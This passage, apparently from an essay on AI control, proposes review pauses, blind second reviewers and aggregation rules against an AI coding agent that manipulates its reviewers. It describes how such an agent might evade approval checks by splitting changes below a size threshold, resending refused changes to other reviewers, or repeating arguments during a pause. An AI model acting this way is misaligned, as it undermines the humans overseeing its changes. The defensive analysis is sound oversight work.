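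Limiting pauses to irreversible decisions also limits the time spent on them. Suppose that 200 of a company's 10,000 code changes are irreversible, and that a second person spends half an hour on each, for a total of 100 hours. If the AI steers the reviewer in one case out of 1,000, the company should expect only 0.2 steered approvals among the 200. Even if the second person always caught them, the check would save time overall only if each one would otherwise cause more than 500 hours of work. A lost database could easily cause that much, while an ordinary bug probably wouldn't. This calculation leaves out any harm from the delay itself.

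#### Keeping the AI out of the pause

A short delay alone probably won't undo the AI's influence. In the experiments that compared AI systems with canvassers and debaters, most of the AI's effect had faded when the researchers checked again months later, but reviewers can't hold a code change for that long. A one-day pause has to work instead by removing a false deadline or allowing an independent check.

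A pause may do little if the reviewer spends it asking the same system whether the change is safe. Like the woman whose bank kept blocking her bitcoin payments, the reviewer would still be hearing from whoever is manipulating them. The pause could even make things worse by giving the AI more time to answer objections. And while a human scammer may give up on a victim who can't pay, an AI agent can easily repeat its argument the next morning.

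A company could therefore close the conversation about that change until the pause ends. It should also block other copies of the same model, because they might well produce the same argument. The reviewer would lose a useful source of explanations, but could still consult the code, the test results and colleagues.

The second signature should come from someone who, like a blind second reviewer, hasn't discussed the change with the AI. Both reviewers should get any alerts about the change, or the company will repeat Barclays' mistake of querying a suspicious payment only with the person who submitted it. The second reviewer also needs evidence from outside the agent's control, because reading the agent's note more slowly would be no better a check than inspecting Talbot's contract.

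#### Approvals that are split up or sent elsewhere

If a company requires a second signature for any change of more than 200 lines, an agent could submit 900 lines as five changes of 180. If one reviewer refuses a change, the agent could reword it and send it to another reviewer. The agent could do this without planning to deceive anyone. It might just have learned that small changes get approved faster.

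The company can respond as Mrs M's bank did, by treating related requests as one. Software could add up the changes an agent makes to the same sensitive part of the code in a week, and apply the rule to the total. It could also show each reviewer any earlier refusal of a similar change, with the reasons. Splitting a change or sending it to a second reviewer is weak evidence of manipulation, because programmers often split large changes to make them easier to review, and the first reviewer may be on holiday. But either is a good reason to apply the check that the agent would otherwise have avoided.

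The company should also look for approvals that bypass the review system. If engineers find the pauses annoying, they may give the agent permission to make changes directly. A fall in the number of held changes could then mean that the riskiest decisions are no longer going through review.

None of these measures has been tested on people whom an AI was trying to steer. The bank cases make them plausible, but even for banks there is no good estimate of how much fraud a delay prevents. A company could test delays by giving reviewers work with planted faults and misleading notes. Some reviewers would decide at once, some after a day in which they could still consult the AI, and some after a day without it. If only the last group caught more faults, the break in contact would matter more than the extra time. If neither delay helped, the company could drop the delay and keep the second signature,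 provided a similar test showed that the signature caught faults.
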